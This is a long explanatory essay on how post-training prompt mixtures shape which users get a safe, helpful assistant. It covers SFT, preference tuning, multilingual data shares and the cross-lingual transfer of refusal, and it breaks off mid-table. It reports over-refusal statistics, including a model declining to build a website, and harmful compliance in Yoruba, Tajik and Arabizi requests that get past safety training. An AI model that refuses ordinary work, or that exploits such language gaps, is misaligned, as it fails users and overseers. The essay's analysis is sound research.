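# Post-training data mixtures and which users get a well-behaved model

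## What post-training is and how its data shares spread good behaviour

Post-training follows pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. It turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers train the model further on a much smaller, more deliberately chosen collection of prompts (requests like those a user might type), together with example answers or judgements about answers. The prompt mixture is the make-up of that collection, including how much of it is in English or Swahili, how much covers mathematics or medical advice, and whose requests it contains.

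An assistant learns good behaviour from its post-training examples, so it matters whose examples they are. A model trained on thousands of dangerous requests in English, each paired with a refusal, may or may not refuse the same requests in Zulu. If it has seen sensitive words mostly in dangerous requests, it may also refuse harmless questions that contain them. One could therefore argue that the mixture is in effect a policy on which users get a careful assistant, even though no developer announces it as one. Judging that argument requires knowing how the training works and how far behaviour learned from one group's prompts carries over to another group.

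### From text predictor to assistant

During pretraining, a model processes a vast body of text and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to give a higher probability to each next word or word fragment. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. For example, if the prompt is "Which cleaning products should I never mix?", the model may continue with an answer or with four more questions about housework, because web pages contain many lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this problem to the training objective, since predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper introduced InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, and later post-training recipes still follow its outline.

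The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone writes a good answer to the cleaning question, say that bleach must never meet ammonia or an acid such as vinegar because the fumes are toxic, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probabilities, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

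which is the pretraining objective again, now on text that somebody chose for the purpose. InstructGPT had about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

Preference tuning comes next. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and people rank them (Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine at a time). One answer to the cleaning question names the dangerous pairs. Another declines, on the ground that the question concerns toxic gas. A sensible labeller prefers the first. A reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, then learns to predict such rankings. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ its loss is

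$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the reward model scores the useful answer two points above the refusal, the loss is about 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by two points, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores apart in the other direction.

In the last step the assistant answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant's weights so as to raise

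$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

on average. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets its size. No human writes or ranks anything here. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for this step had no labels at all, so the developers' only contribution to the data was the choice of prompts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*). *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether a sum is correct.

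At each of these steps, the training signal acts only on the prompts it is given. Ryan and colleagues gave an open reward model called Starling 554 questions about countries, such as "which country has the best flag?", and found that its ranking of countries closely tracked a 2017 Gallup poll of American adults (a rank correlation of 0.926). Yet the language model that its developers had tuned with this reward model ranked countries much as its pretrained ancestor did. They suggest that the reward model's preferences cannot reach the language model if such questions never come up during tuning. This is an inference, because they compared finished models and did not retrain any, but it is what the mechanics of tuning would suggest.

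### Two ways to fail

Judging whether a model is well-behaved takes at least two measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses; *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals as well as full ones. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which calls these the violation rate and the false refusal rate, explains that both are needed because a model that refuses every request has a perfect violation rate but is useless.

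The question about cleaning products counts towards the second rate. A harmful version, in which the user asks what to mix in order to gas a neighbour, counts towards the first. The two prompts share most of their vocabulary. If every training prompt that mentions toxic fumes comes with a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing any prompt that mentions them. To address this, Meta added what it calls borderline prompts, which are similar to the harmful ones but deserve a helpful answer. Its developers found SFT highly effective once they had balanced the ratio of harmful to borderline examples.

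*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models, so models that refuse fewer harmless requests do not tend to comply with more harmful ones. Over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. In one case, Llama-3-8B declined to build a website on the grounds that it would feature "debatable content".

That result still allows for a trade-off within a single model as its developer changes the data. Meta's team found one when it trained models on different blends of safety and helpfulness data, and its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to reach comparable safety. But the audit shows that one rate can't be inferred from the other. A low attack success rate among Swahili speakers could mean that their assistant is careful or that it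 declines most of what they ask.

### What a share of the mixture does

Suppose the training set has $n$ examples, and $n_g$ of them come from group $g$, which might be a language, a dialect or a type of task. Training minimises the average loss over all the examples. Collect the terms by group and the average becomes

$$L(\theta)=\sum_g \alpha_g\,L_g(\theta),\qquad \alpha_g=\frac{n_g}{n},$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$'s examples alone. Nothing has happened here except bookkeeping. The weights $\alpha_g$ are in the objective whether or not anyone thought of them as weights, because they are simply the shares of the mixture.

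The groups' shares of the data hardly matter when a change to the model helps every group. They matter when groups compete for a small model's capacity or conflict over how the model should respond to a borderline phrase. With shares of 90% and 10%, a change that lowers the large group's loss by one unit lowers the total loss as long as it raises the small group's loss by less than nine. A developer can set this tradeoff between two groups of users just by downloading a dataset. A group with no examples doesn't count toward the total loss, so its users get only the behaviour that carries over from the other groups.

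The shares of the mixture are also distinct from the shares of the population. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the error that a whole population experiences as $\sum_g \gamma_g R_g$, where $R_g$ is the error rate in group $g$ and $\gamma_g$ is that group's share of the people. One might expect the best training set to copy those proportions. It generally does not, even for someone who cares only about the average. Rolf and colleagues assume that a group's error falls as a power $p$ of the number of its own examples, plus a term that depends on the total. The share that minimises the average error is then

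$$\alpha_g^*=\frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h(\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}},$$

with $\sigma_g$ for how strongly the group's error depends on having its own data. If $\sigma_g$ is the same for everyone and error falls with the square root of the data ($p=1/2$), a group that makes up 10% of the population should get about 19% of the examples. The reason is diminishing returns: the hundredth example from a small group teaches more than the ten-thousandth from a large one. Rolf and colleagues tested their law on ordinary classifiers and found that the exponent often differed from group to group, so the 19% is a guide to the direction of the correction and no more.

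A developer who can't rebalance a lopsided dataset can also give the rare group's examples more weight in training. This imitates a different mixture, but when the group is tiny, the result depends on a handful of examples. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, the composition of the data affected performance more consistently than weighting did.

How do real shares come about? The Olmo 3 team published its counts, so one can look. The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model has about 2.27 million examples. Mathematics and science make up 42% of them, code 30%, safety prompts about 4%, and a multilingual collection called Aya a little over 4%. (Repetition inflates some of this. The largest mathematics source repeats each prompt up to 16 times with different answers, which raises its weight in the sum just as new prompts would.)

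To choose the blend, the developers started from a base of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and compared scores on a set of benchmarks. Adding the multilingual dataset Aya raised the average from 39.2 to 41.9, and adding the safety data raised it to 40.9. Each dataset helped on at least one benchmark, so the developers included some of each. The nine benchmarks that the report lists for these trials cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, chat and instruction following. None tests safety or answers in a language other than English, though the finished models were later tested for safety. In these trials, the multilingual data was therefore judged by its effect on English scores, and the assistant's behaviour in a language such as Swahili had no direct weight, without anyone having to decide that it should have none.

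### An invented example with two languages

How much such a number matters depends on how well behaviour carries over from one group to another. An example with invented figures makes this plain. A developer can afford 10,000 safety prompts. Of the users, 90% write English and 10% write Swahili. The failure rate in each language, here the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, is

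$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=n_{\text{own}}+t\,n_{\text{other}}.$$

A group's effective number of prompts is the number of its own prompts plus a fraction $t$ of the other group's. This fraction ranges from $t=0$, where nothing learned in one language helps in the other, to $t=1$, where a prompt helps equally in both.

| Transfer $t$ | English / Swahili prompts | English failures | Swahili failures | Average over users |
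|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 / 0 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 1.90% |
| 0.01 | 8,000 / 2,000 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 1.22% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.41% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 / 0 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.04% |
| 0.5 | 8,000 / 2,000 | 1.05% | 1.3% | 1.08% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 1.15% | 1.15% | 1.15% |

When transfer between languages is poor, an all-English mixture of 10,000 prompts helps Swahili speakers only as much as 100 Swahili prompts would, and their failure rate is ten times that of everyone else. If 10,000 harmful requests arrive in proportion to the users, the model complies with 90 of the 9,000 in English and 100 of the 1,000 in Swahili. Swahili requests therefore make up a tenth of the traffic but produce more than half of the harm.

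Moving 2,000 prompts into Swahili raises the rate of bad behaviour for English speakers by about a tenth of a percentage point and lowers it for Swahili speakers by nearly eight points. This brings the average very close to the lowest that any split can reach, which occurs at around 1,800 Swahili prompts. An equal split removes the gap between the two groups but raises the average again. Measurement can't settle whether the developer should choose the lowest average or equal treatment, because that is a judgement about fairness.

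With good transfer, most of this disappears. At $t=0.5$ the all-English mixture gives 1% and 1.4%, and moving prompts from English to Swahili makes the average slightly worse. Under this formula, the all-English mixture has the lowest average once $t$ passes about 0.23. Neglecting Swahili is therefore a serious failing when transfer is poor but close to harmless when it is good. The choice of mixture matters more the worse behaviour transfers, so $t$ has to be measured.

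The toy formula is similar in form to a law that *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) fitted to 774 multilingual training runs. In that law, a language's effective data is its own text plus a weighted amount of text in other languages, with a discount for repetition. Giving a few languages their own weights raised the share of variation the law explained on unseen mixtures from 0.66 to 0.82. The real weights vary more than a single $t$ can capture. They are higher between languages that share a script or a family, and for Urdu and Pashto the measured transfer was significantly negative with every other language in the comparison, which the toy formula does not allow for. However, *ATLAS* measured how well a model predicts text, and a model could learn to read a language fluently without carrying over its habit of refusing from English.

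Fine-tuning experiments also show that it is risky to guess how a group's share of the data will affect a model's accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of several pretrained classifiers on eleven versions of a dataset, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total size fixed. A model for reading chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any, but a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if that source was missing from the fine-tuning data.

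The distance between groups in the pretrained model's internal representations predicted which groups would need their own examples better than a group's rarity in the earlier data or its poor starting score, neither of which was reliable. The models tested were yes-or-no classifiers, not assistants, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about refusals. On refusals, Meta's developers report that safety learned in English "does not readily transfer" to other languages, and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) adds that it transfers better between related languages.

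### Is the mixture a policy choice?

When a developer chooses whose prompts go into post-training and whose judgement of the answers counts, it also determines how well the model behaves for different users, without telling them.

Ryan and colleagues contrast pretraining, where the data are largely whatever the internet contains, with the later stages, where developers control who gives feedback, which prompts are in scope and who writes the example answers. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues list three groups that influenced InstructGPT's training, without claiming that they were the right people to ask: about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia; the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions; and OpenAI's customers, who came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. More than 96% of the data was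 English.

Meta tried different safety blends, measured both error rates and tailored the blend to each size of model, so the blend is fairly clearly under its control. Such choices often go unannounced. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fixing It in Post* that most post-training datasets remain proprietary, and that even the open ones often omit which experiments determined their ratios.

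The case against starts with scarcity, because many languages have few prompts and few people whom a developer could readily hire to judge the answers. Ouyang and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to have humans supervise a model on every task it performs. They had some reason to hope this would be unnecessary. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages although its training data contained very few such instructions, but it often replied in English. A developer who relies on transfer may therefore be making a reasonable bet that $t$ is high.

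Pretraining also limits what post-training can achieve. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, tried removing all multilingual data from their SFT mixture because the underlying model had not been trained for multilingual tasks. If a model can barely write a language, a few thousand safety prompts in that language may help very little, and the gap between users predates post-training.

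Finally, there is often no sign that anyone meant to favour particular users. Ryan and colleagues, whose paper has "unintended" in its title, found that the SFT data for Tülu 2, which its developers meant to be English, was about 13% other languages, and that this accident probably improved the model's reading comprehension in those languages, including Korean.

Of these objections, the lack of intent seems the weakest. A city that plans its buses without thinking about night-shift workers still strands them, and it can still change the timetable. Scarcity and pretraining are harder to answer because, if those objections are right, no better mixture was available and "choice" is the wrong word, even if the outcome looks like one. The claim therefore holds only if the difference between users changes with the mixture when the pretrained model stays the same, and if a developer could have had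 a better mixture at a bearable cost. Even a large gap between English and Swahili speakers does not establish either condition by itself.

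## Where the training prompts come from and whose are missing

Whether a developer could have used a better mixture depends first on which prompts it could get. Developers take prompts from their own product logs, people they ask to write them, datasets published by others, and other language models. All of these sources represent some users better than others, mostly for reasons unrelated to who needs a careful assistant.

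### Conversations with users

A company with a popular chatbot already has a huge number of real requests. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default. The current terms of three large developers show that, in practice, this default applies to consumers.

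OpenAI may train on what an individual types into ChatGPT unless that person opts out or uses a temporary chat, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026. It does not train on ChatGPT Enterprise conversations or on requests sent through its API (the interface that lets other companies build a model into their own products) unless the organisation opts in. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* applies the same exclusion to the editions for universities, schoolteachers and healthcare.

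Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* ties training to a setting called Keep Activity. While it is on, Google may train on a consumer's chats. Human reviewers read some of these chats, mark poor or harmful answers and suggest better ones. If the user turns the setting off, Google stops training on new chats, except those sent with feedback. Google promises businesses, schools and public bodies that it will not train its models on their prompts without permission.

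Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on the chats of consumers who had switched the option on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the company may now use chats unless the user disables the setting. Anthropic still describes these as conversations whose users have "opted into" training. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, the new terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans but not its products for workplaces, governments and education, or the API. Under Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may use chats that its systems flag for safety review even if the user has disabled the setting, including to train models for its safeguards team. If the flagging works better in English than in Amharic, safeguards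 trained on the flagged chats probably will too.

The logs over-represent people who use the consumer app directly and keep its default settings. By default, they don't include conversations from a nurse who uses her hospital's edition or a farmer who texts questions to an advice service built on an API. In a country where most people reach a model through services like the farmer's, the logs could miss much of the population, though outsiders can't easily tell how much.

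The missing prompts are also unlikely to be a random sample of subjects. Someone with a question about an abortion, a debt or an expired visa has more reason to choose a temporary chat than someone who wants a recipe. Yet a model needs to be trained on sensitive, legitimate questions if it is to stop refusing them. Excluding these chats from training protects the people who ask but leaves the mixture short of such questions, and it's hard to see how a company could fill that gap without weakening the protection.

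Developers without a large chatbot can use logs that others have published. *Olmo 3* reports that the developers took chat prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to train the version of the model that answers without a long chain of reasoning. They also replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The users of one company's chatbot therefore helped decide which questions another organisation's model was trained on, and a newer commercial model shaped how it learned to answer them.

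### Prompts that people write on request

Paying people to write prompts gives a developer more control, but the prompts reflect the habits of whoever takes the job. OpenAI did report who InstructGPT's contractors were. Ryan and colleagues observe that most human-written preference datasets since then don't describe their annotators, so it's often unclear who is over-represented in them.

A developer can also recruit prompt writers more widely. Volunteers from a multilingual community wrote the prompts of the Aya Dataset in more than 60 languages. One asks about the festival of Baisakh Purnima and why people visit Lumbini, the Buddha's birthplace, a question that a contractor in Ohio would be unlikely to think of. But the Aya Dataset is much smaller than Dolci Instruct SFT, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3's instruct model. It has about 204,000 examples, according to *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu,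 Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), whereas Dolci Instruct SFT has 2.15 million.

### Languages in public datasets

Most open models start from datasets that somebody else assembled, and these have sometimes contained languages that nobody meant to include. In 2024, Ryan and colleagues ran language identification over the SFT data of two chat models of the time, Tülu 2 and Zephyr. Zephyr's data, UltraChat, was 99.9% English, with 876 Spanish examples and four Korean ones among 1.46 million. Tülu 2's data was 86.9% English and accidentally included other languages, such as Spanish (2.5% of the data), French (2.3%) and Korean (1.8%).

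Users supplied most of the non-English data that was included by accident. Of roughly 170,000 such examples, about 142,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share. Ryan and colleagues suspect that UltraChat contributed fewer because it went through a more aggressive language filter. Routine cleaning of this kind can remove most of the world's languages from a dataset.

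Even without such a filter, languages that enter the data only by chance are poorly covered. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, but the Tülu data had only 71 Bengali examples out of 1.32 million, or about 0.005%. (The paper prints a figure roughly 100 times smaller, apparently a fraction mislabeled as a percentage.) UltraChat had no Bengali examples.

Ryan and colleagues then tested the chat models in nine languages. In one test, the model found the answer to a question in a short passage and wrote it out. In the other, it read a passage and chose among four lettered answers. Post-training helped more often than one might expect from such English-heavy data. Tülu improved in six of the nine languages on the written-answer test and in all nine on the multiple-choice test. Zephyr, whose SFT data was almost entirely English, got significantly worse in six languages on the written-answer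 test. In Bengali, all four chat models got worse on that test: Llama 2 Chat by 12.7%, Zephyr by 9.7%, Tülu by 8.2% and Starling by 0.8%.

Ryan and colleagues plausibly attribute the Bengali losses to the missing Bengali data, but nobody has yet shown that one caused the other. They compared finished models that differ in much besides their language counts, and they did not add Bengali examples to see whether the loss went away. Tülu also improved at multiple-choice questions in Bengali, with the same 71 examples. Answering those questions requires choosing a letter, not writing Bengali, so perhaps English-heavy training damaged the model's readiness to write the language but left its understanding intact.

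Recent open mixtures deliberately include small amounts of data in languages other than English. In the SFT set for Olmo 3's reasoning model, the share is about 4%. For the preference data of Olmo 3's instruct model, *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) lists 26,706 safety pairs and 6,500 multilingual ones, or about 10% and 2.5% of the total. The list puts safety and multilingual data in separate categories, so it is unclear where a dangerous request in Wolof would belong.

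The multilingual pairs also differ in length. Their rejected answers average 2,846 tokens (word fragments) and their preferred answers 570, while in most other categories the two are much closer. A model could match the preferences in most of these pairs by learning to be brief, so even the 2.5% may overstate how much they teach about answering well in other languages.

Which languages get attention depends a good deal on who builds the model. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss family of open models, lists among its released data separate SFT and preference sets for Africa and a post-training set for Romansh, a national language of Switzerland with fewer than 100,000 speakers. Bengali speakers outnumber Romansh speakers by thousands to one, but they had no comparable advocate when the Tülu data was assembled.

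### Prompts that models write

A developer who runs short of prompts can have a model write more or translate existing ones. To build a multilingual training set, Sahu and colleagues translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages, which gave them 3.1 million examples. This is an inexpensive way to teach a model to respond in many languages, but all 67 languages end up with the same 50,000 prompts, so the data still leaves out people who would have asked something else.

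Counting languages can't reveal that kind of absence, so Sahu and colleagues looked for cultural content directly. They used Command A, a Cohere language model, to tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets used in pretraining, post-training, evaluation and real conversations. A sample counted as cultural if it concerned knowledge about a culture, its preferences, its social conventions or biases about its members, or if it mentioned things like local food and holidays. The model also tagged each sample's topic, the place it concerned and, for post-training data, the task. A separate tool identified the language. The table gives the percentage of cultural samples in four of the datasets, and its last row gives the share of mathematics.

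| | CulturaX (pretraining) | Dolci (SFT) | UltraFeedback (preferences) | OpenThoughts (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 65.0% | 12.1% | 17.9% | 0.8% |
| Humanities and arts | 88.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 26.0% |
| Social sciences | 87.3% | 39.5% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Medicine | 30.2% | 6.4% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Mathematics | 18.3% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| *Mathematics as a share of samples* | 0.1% | 42% | 4% | 89% |

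Cultural content falls steeply after pretraining, which is why Sahu and colleagues call the pattern a funnel. The share does not fall at every stage, because it is higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci, although the paper's text gives the opposite order. The Dolci sample leaves out code and tool-use data, so the cultural share of the full dataset must be lower than 12%.

Sahu and colleagues' main explanation is the heavy weight of mathematics, code and other technical subjects in post-training. By a rough calculation from their figures, if Dolci kept its mix of topics but had the same share of text with a tagged cultural element within each topic as CulturaX's web text, the total share would be about 35%. If Dolci instead had the web's mix of topics and kept its own rates within each topic, the total would be about 26%. The technical focus therefore matters a lot, but it can't be the full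 explanation, because a question about medicine or history in Dolci is also much less likely to have a tagged cultural element than a web page on the same subject.

Some of that second effect may come from the method. The model tagged whole documents in the pretraining data but only the prompts in the post-training data, and a long page about diabetes is much more likely to mention Ramadan than a one-line question. The pretraining sample is also unusually multilingual, with 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each of the other languages. This probably matters less, since Sahu and colleagues found that adding languages soon stops raising the cultural share.

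The tag is also imprecise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among three human annotators on the cultural category ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, depending on the language. The drop from 65% to 12% is too large for noisy labels to explain, but they might explain the difference between 12% and 18%.

Adding languages brought in more places, even where it did not raise the share of cultural content, but the coverage is lopsided. In the Spanish part of CulturaX, 32% of the cultural samples with a known location concern Spain and 13% concern Mexico, which has more than twice Spain's population. India is the most frequent location in both CulturaX and Dolci. Only one African country and one South American country are among the top 50 locations in CulturaX. You therefore can't tell much from an overall figure for Spanish or English about whether a Bolivian or a Ghanaian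 will find familiar questions in the data.

Sahu and colleagues tested in two ways whether more cultural data in post-training would help, using small models from the Tiny Aya family, which have 3.35 billion parameters. They first took a finished assistant and trained it further on only the cultural part of their translated dataset, about 475,000 examples. They called the results "disappointing". Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, which tests judgement about social norms in different countries, but fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, which tests everyday cultural knowledge, and by 5 points on mathematics in several languages.

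In the second experiment, the researchers labelled the whole dataset. They attached the labels to the end of each prompt and the start of its answer, then removed them from half of the prompts so that the model would learn to supply them itself. Compared with training on the same data without labels, this raised accuracy on NormAd by 8 points, on BBQ (a test of social bias) by 6 and on a multilingual knowledge test by 2.3. Accuracy on mathematics did not change, and accuracy on BLEnD fell by 1 point. Cohere's own summary, *The Culture Funnel* (2026), leaves the BLEnD loss out of its list of results.

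These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". The labels improved the model's behaviour without adding any cultural prompts. When Sahu and colleagues raised the cultural share by discarding all other data, the model barely improved. They note that other researchers have had more success with data written for the purpose, so the cultural prompts found in a translated English mixture may be the wrong material. As they acknowledge, the experiments don't establish how much cultural data a good assistant needs.

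### Why safety prompts are scarcer still

The shortage is worst for the prompts that teach a model what to refuse. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets for evaluating or improving safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are only in English, ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one dataset each. The remaining 16 combine English with other languages. One of those covers 106 languages through machine translation from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages.

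Researchers made 112 of the 144 datasets for evaluation, and only six consist of good example conversations created for training, so the figure is indirect evidence about what developers train on. It does describe the datasets an outside developer would have to start from. The same prompts also tend to recur, because 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their prompts from older ones.

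Real users contribute little to safety datasets. People, mostly the researchers themselves, wrote about half of the datasets by hand, and language models, usually some version of GPT-3.5, generated another 21 in full. The five universities and non-profit organisations with the most datasets are all American. Much of what the field knows about dangerous requests therefore comes from English prompts that researchers or language models wrote to imitate dangerous users.

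Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but only one dataset of its own, so a lack of speakers can't explain this gap. Part of the reason is that using a model to generate or translate data works badly when the text is harmful. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to make synthetic safety data: a model writes something harmful, then criticises and revises it according to written principles, and the two versions become a preference pair. But a model with safety training may refuse to write the harmful version. It may also refuse to translate a request for poison gas into Yoruba, or soften it, so that the Yoruba prompt no longer trains the same behaviour as the English one. Developers can use a translation program or a model without safety training instead, but these tools are generally weakest in the languages where the data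 is most needed.

Rewriting harmful prompts as harmless ones is easier than the reverse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which builds multilingual safety data from templates, used Google's Gemma model to rewrite short harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same sentence frame, keeping the sensitive words where they still sounded natural. Without the harmless versions, the safety data would have paired short requests beginning "Write" or "Explain" almost only with refusals. Templates also save work because a few sentence frames can yield many prompts, though these cover only the harms that someone thought to include. In one English example from Röttger and colleagues' review, 26 frames and about 600 descriptions of people produced 459,800 test cases.

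To write safety training prompts in another language, a developer needs native speakers, especially red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They have to know what does damage in their society and be willing to spend their days writing abuse and requests for weapons. Someone who understands the place must then check the results. Yong and colleagues want linguists, cultural anthropologists and native speakers involved. Much of this cost recurs with each language, while the number of users protected shrinks as the developer moves to less widely used languages. A company may therefore stop after eight or ten languages for ordinary commercial reasons.

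Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a report on them. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Other developers may have done such work without reporting it. Academic safety research also concentrates on English. Of the 2024 conference papers on safety that they reviewed, 118 studied only English and 35 studied other languages. Yong and colleagues describe the gap between the two as widening, and in absolute numbers it is, but the non-English share has moved between about 14% and 27% since 2020 without a clear trend.

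Even good translations of English prompts leave out local harms. In Southeast Asia, "banana" is an insult for a person of Asian descent who has supposedly adopted Western values, yellow outside and white inside. No translated list of English slurs would include it. A model can also mistake harmless language for an insult. Yong and colleagues give the example of a Chinese word that literally means "dick" but can also praise someone's remarkable talent. A model trained on it only as an obscenity might refuse a request that uses it as praise.

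Translated prompts also tend to use standard spelling, but many Arabic speakers type Arabic in Latin letters (Arabizi), and many bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence. Yong and colleagues cite experiments in which models that behaved safely in standard Arabic script gave harmful answers when the request was in Arabizi.

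## How refusal learned in one language carries over to others

Safety prompts are scarce outside English, so a developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests in Yoruba mostly has to rely on cross-lingual transfer from English. The invented example represented this transfer with a single number, $t$, but in a real model it depends on how the model processes a request before answering.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

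Suppose a model has learned from English examples to refuse when someone asks how to poison a neighbour's well. To refuse the same request in Yoruba, it must first recognise the request as harmful, meaning only that its internal activity differs from its activity on a harmless request. That difference must then trigger the refusal it learned in English. A model that can't read Yoruba won't recognise the harm. Another model may recognise it and still explain how to poison the well, because that recognition isn't connected to the refusal.

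Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) point out in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that the user gets a harmful answer whether the model can't understand the request or understands it but doesn't refuse, so the two failures look the same from outside. The remedies differ, because a model that can't read Yoruba needs more Yoruba text in pretraining. If only the connection to refusal is missing, adding a small number of Yoruba safety examples to the prompt mixture might supply it.

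Most researchers have blamed pretraining when refusal fails to carry over to low-resource languages, according to the systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Small models do often fail to understand harmful requests in these languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to summarise, in English, the goal of harmful requests written in different languages. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages.

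A model can also appear safe because it fails to understand the language. When the researchers audited 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that their judge model had labelled harmless, only 40% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model deflected over the language or tried to write in it and failed. In larger models, real refusals were the biggest category in every language. A small model may therefore have a low attack success rate in a language it handles badly, and that rate could rise as the model gets better at the language.

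### A shared direction for refusal

While a model processes a prompt, each layer holds a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations over many harmful prompts and do the same for harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and they can score a new prompt by how far its activations lie along it. In English, this score is closely tied to whether the model refuses.

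Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether other languages have their own refusal directions. They translated English prompts into 13 languages, computed a direction for each, and found that the directions were roughly parallel. Changing a model's activity along the English direction also changed how often it refused in other languages, and directions from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. When the researchers strengthened the English direction in Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), the model stopped complying with harmful requests in most of the languages.

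A model does not seem to learn refusal separately for each language. This helps developers whose data is mostly English, because a new language can connect to the refusal mechanism the model already has. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps between languages to weaker recognition of harmful prompts. Outside English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap more, so a harmful prompt activates the shared refusal mechanism less strongly.

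Their measurements only partly fit that explanation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German on a measure where higher scores mean the two clusters separate more cleanly. Yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Yoruba was also the exception when the researchers strengthened the English direction, with Gemma's compliance falling only from 58% to 28%.

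Before computing each direction, Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. This is reasonable for studying refusal, but the directions therefore come from the prompts on which refusal had already carried over best. The claim in the paper's title is accordingly limited to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably.

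### Where the connection weakens

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that comparison, so it could have been a special case. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from China.

| | English | Belarusian | Yoruba | Bashkir | Tajik |
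|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 4.9% | 24.7% | 61.5% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Separation of harmful from harmless prompts | 0.356 | 0.169 | 0.085 | 0.046 | 0.065 |

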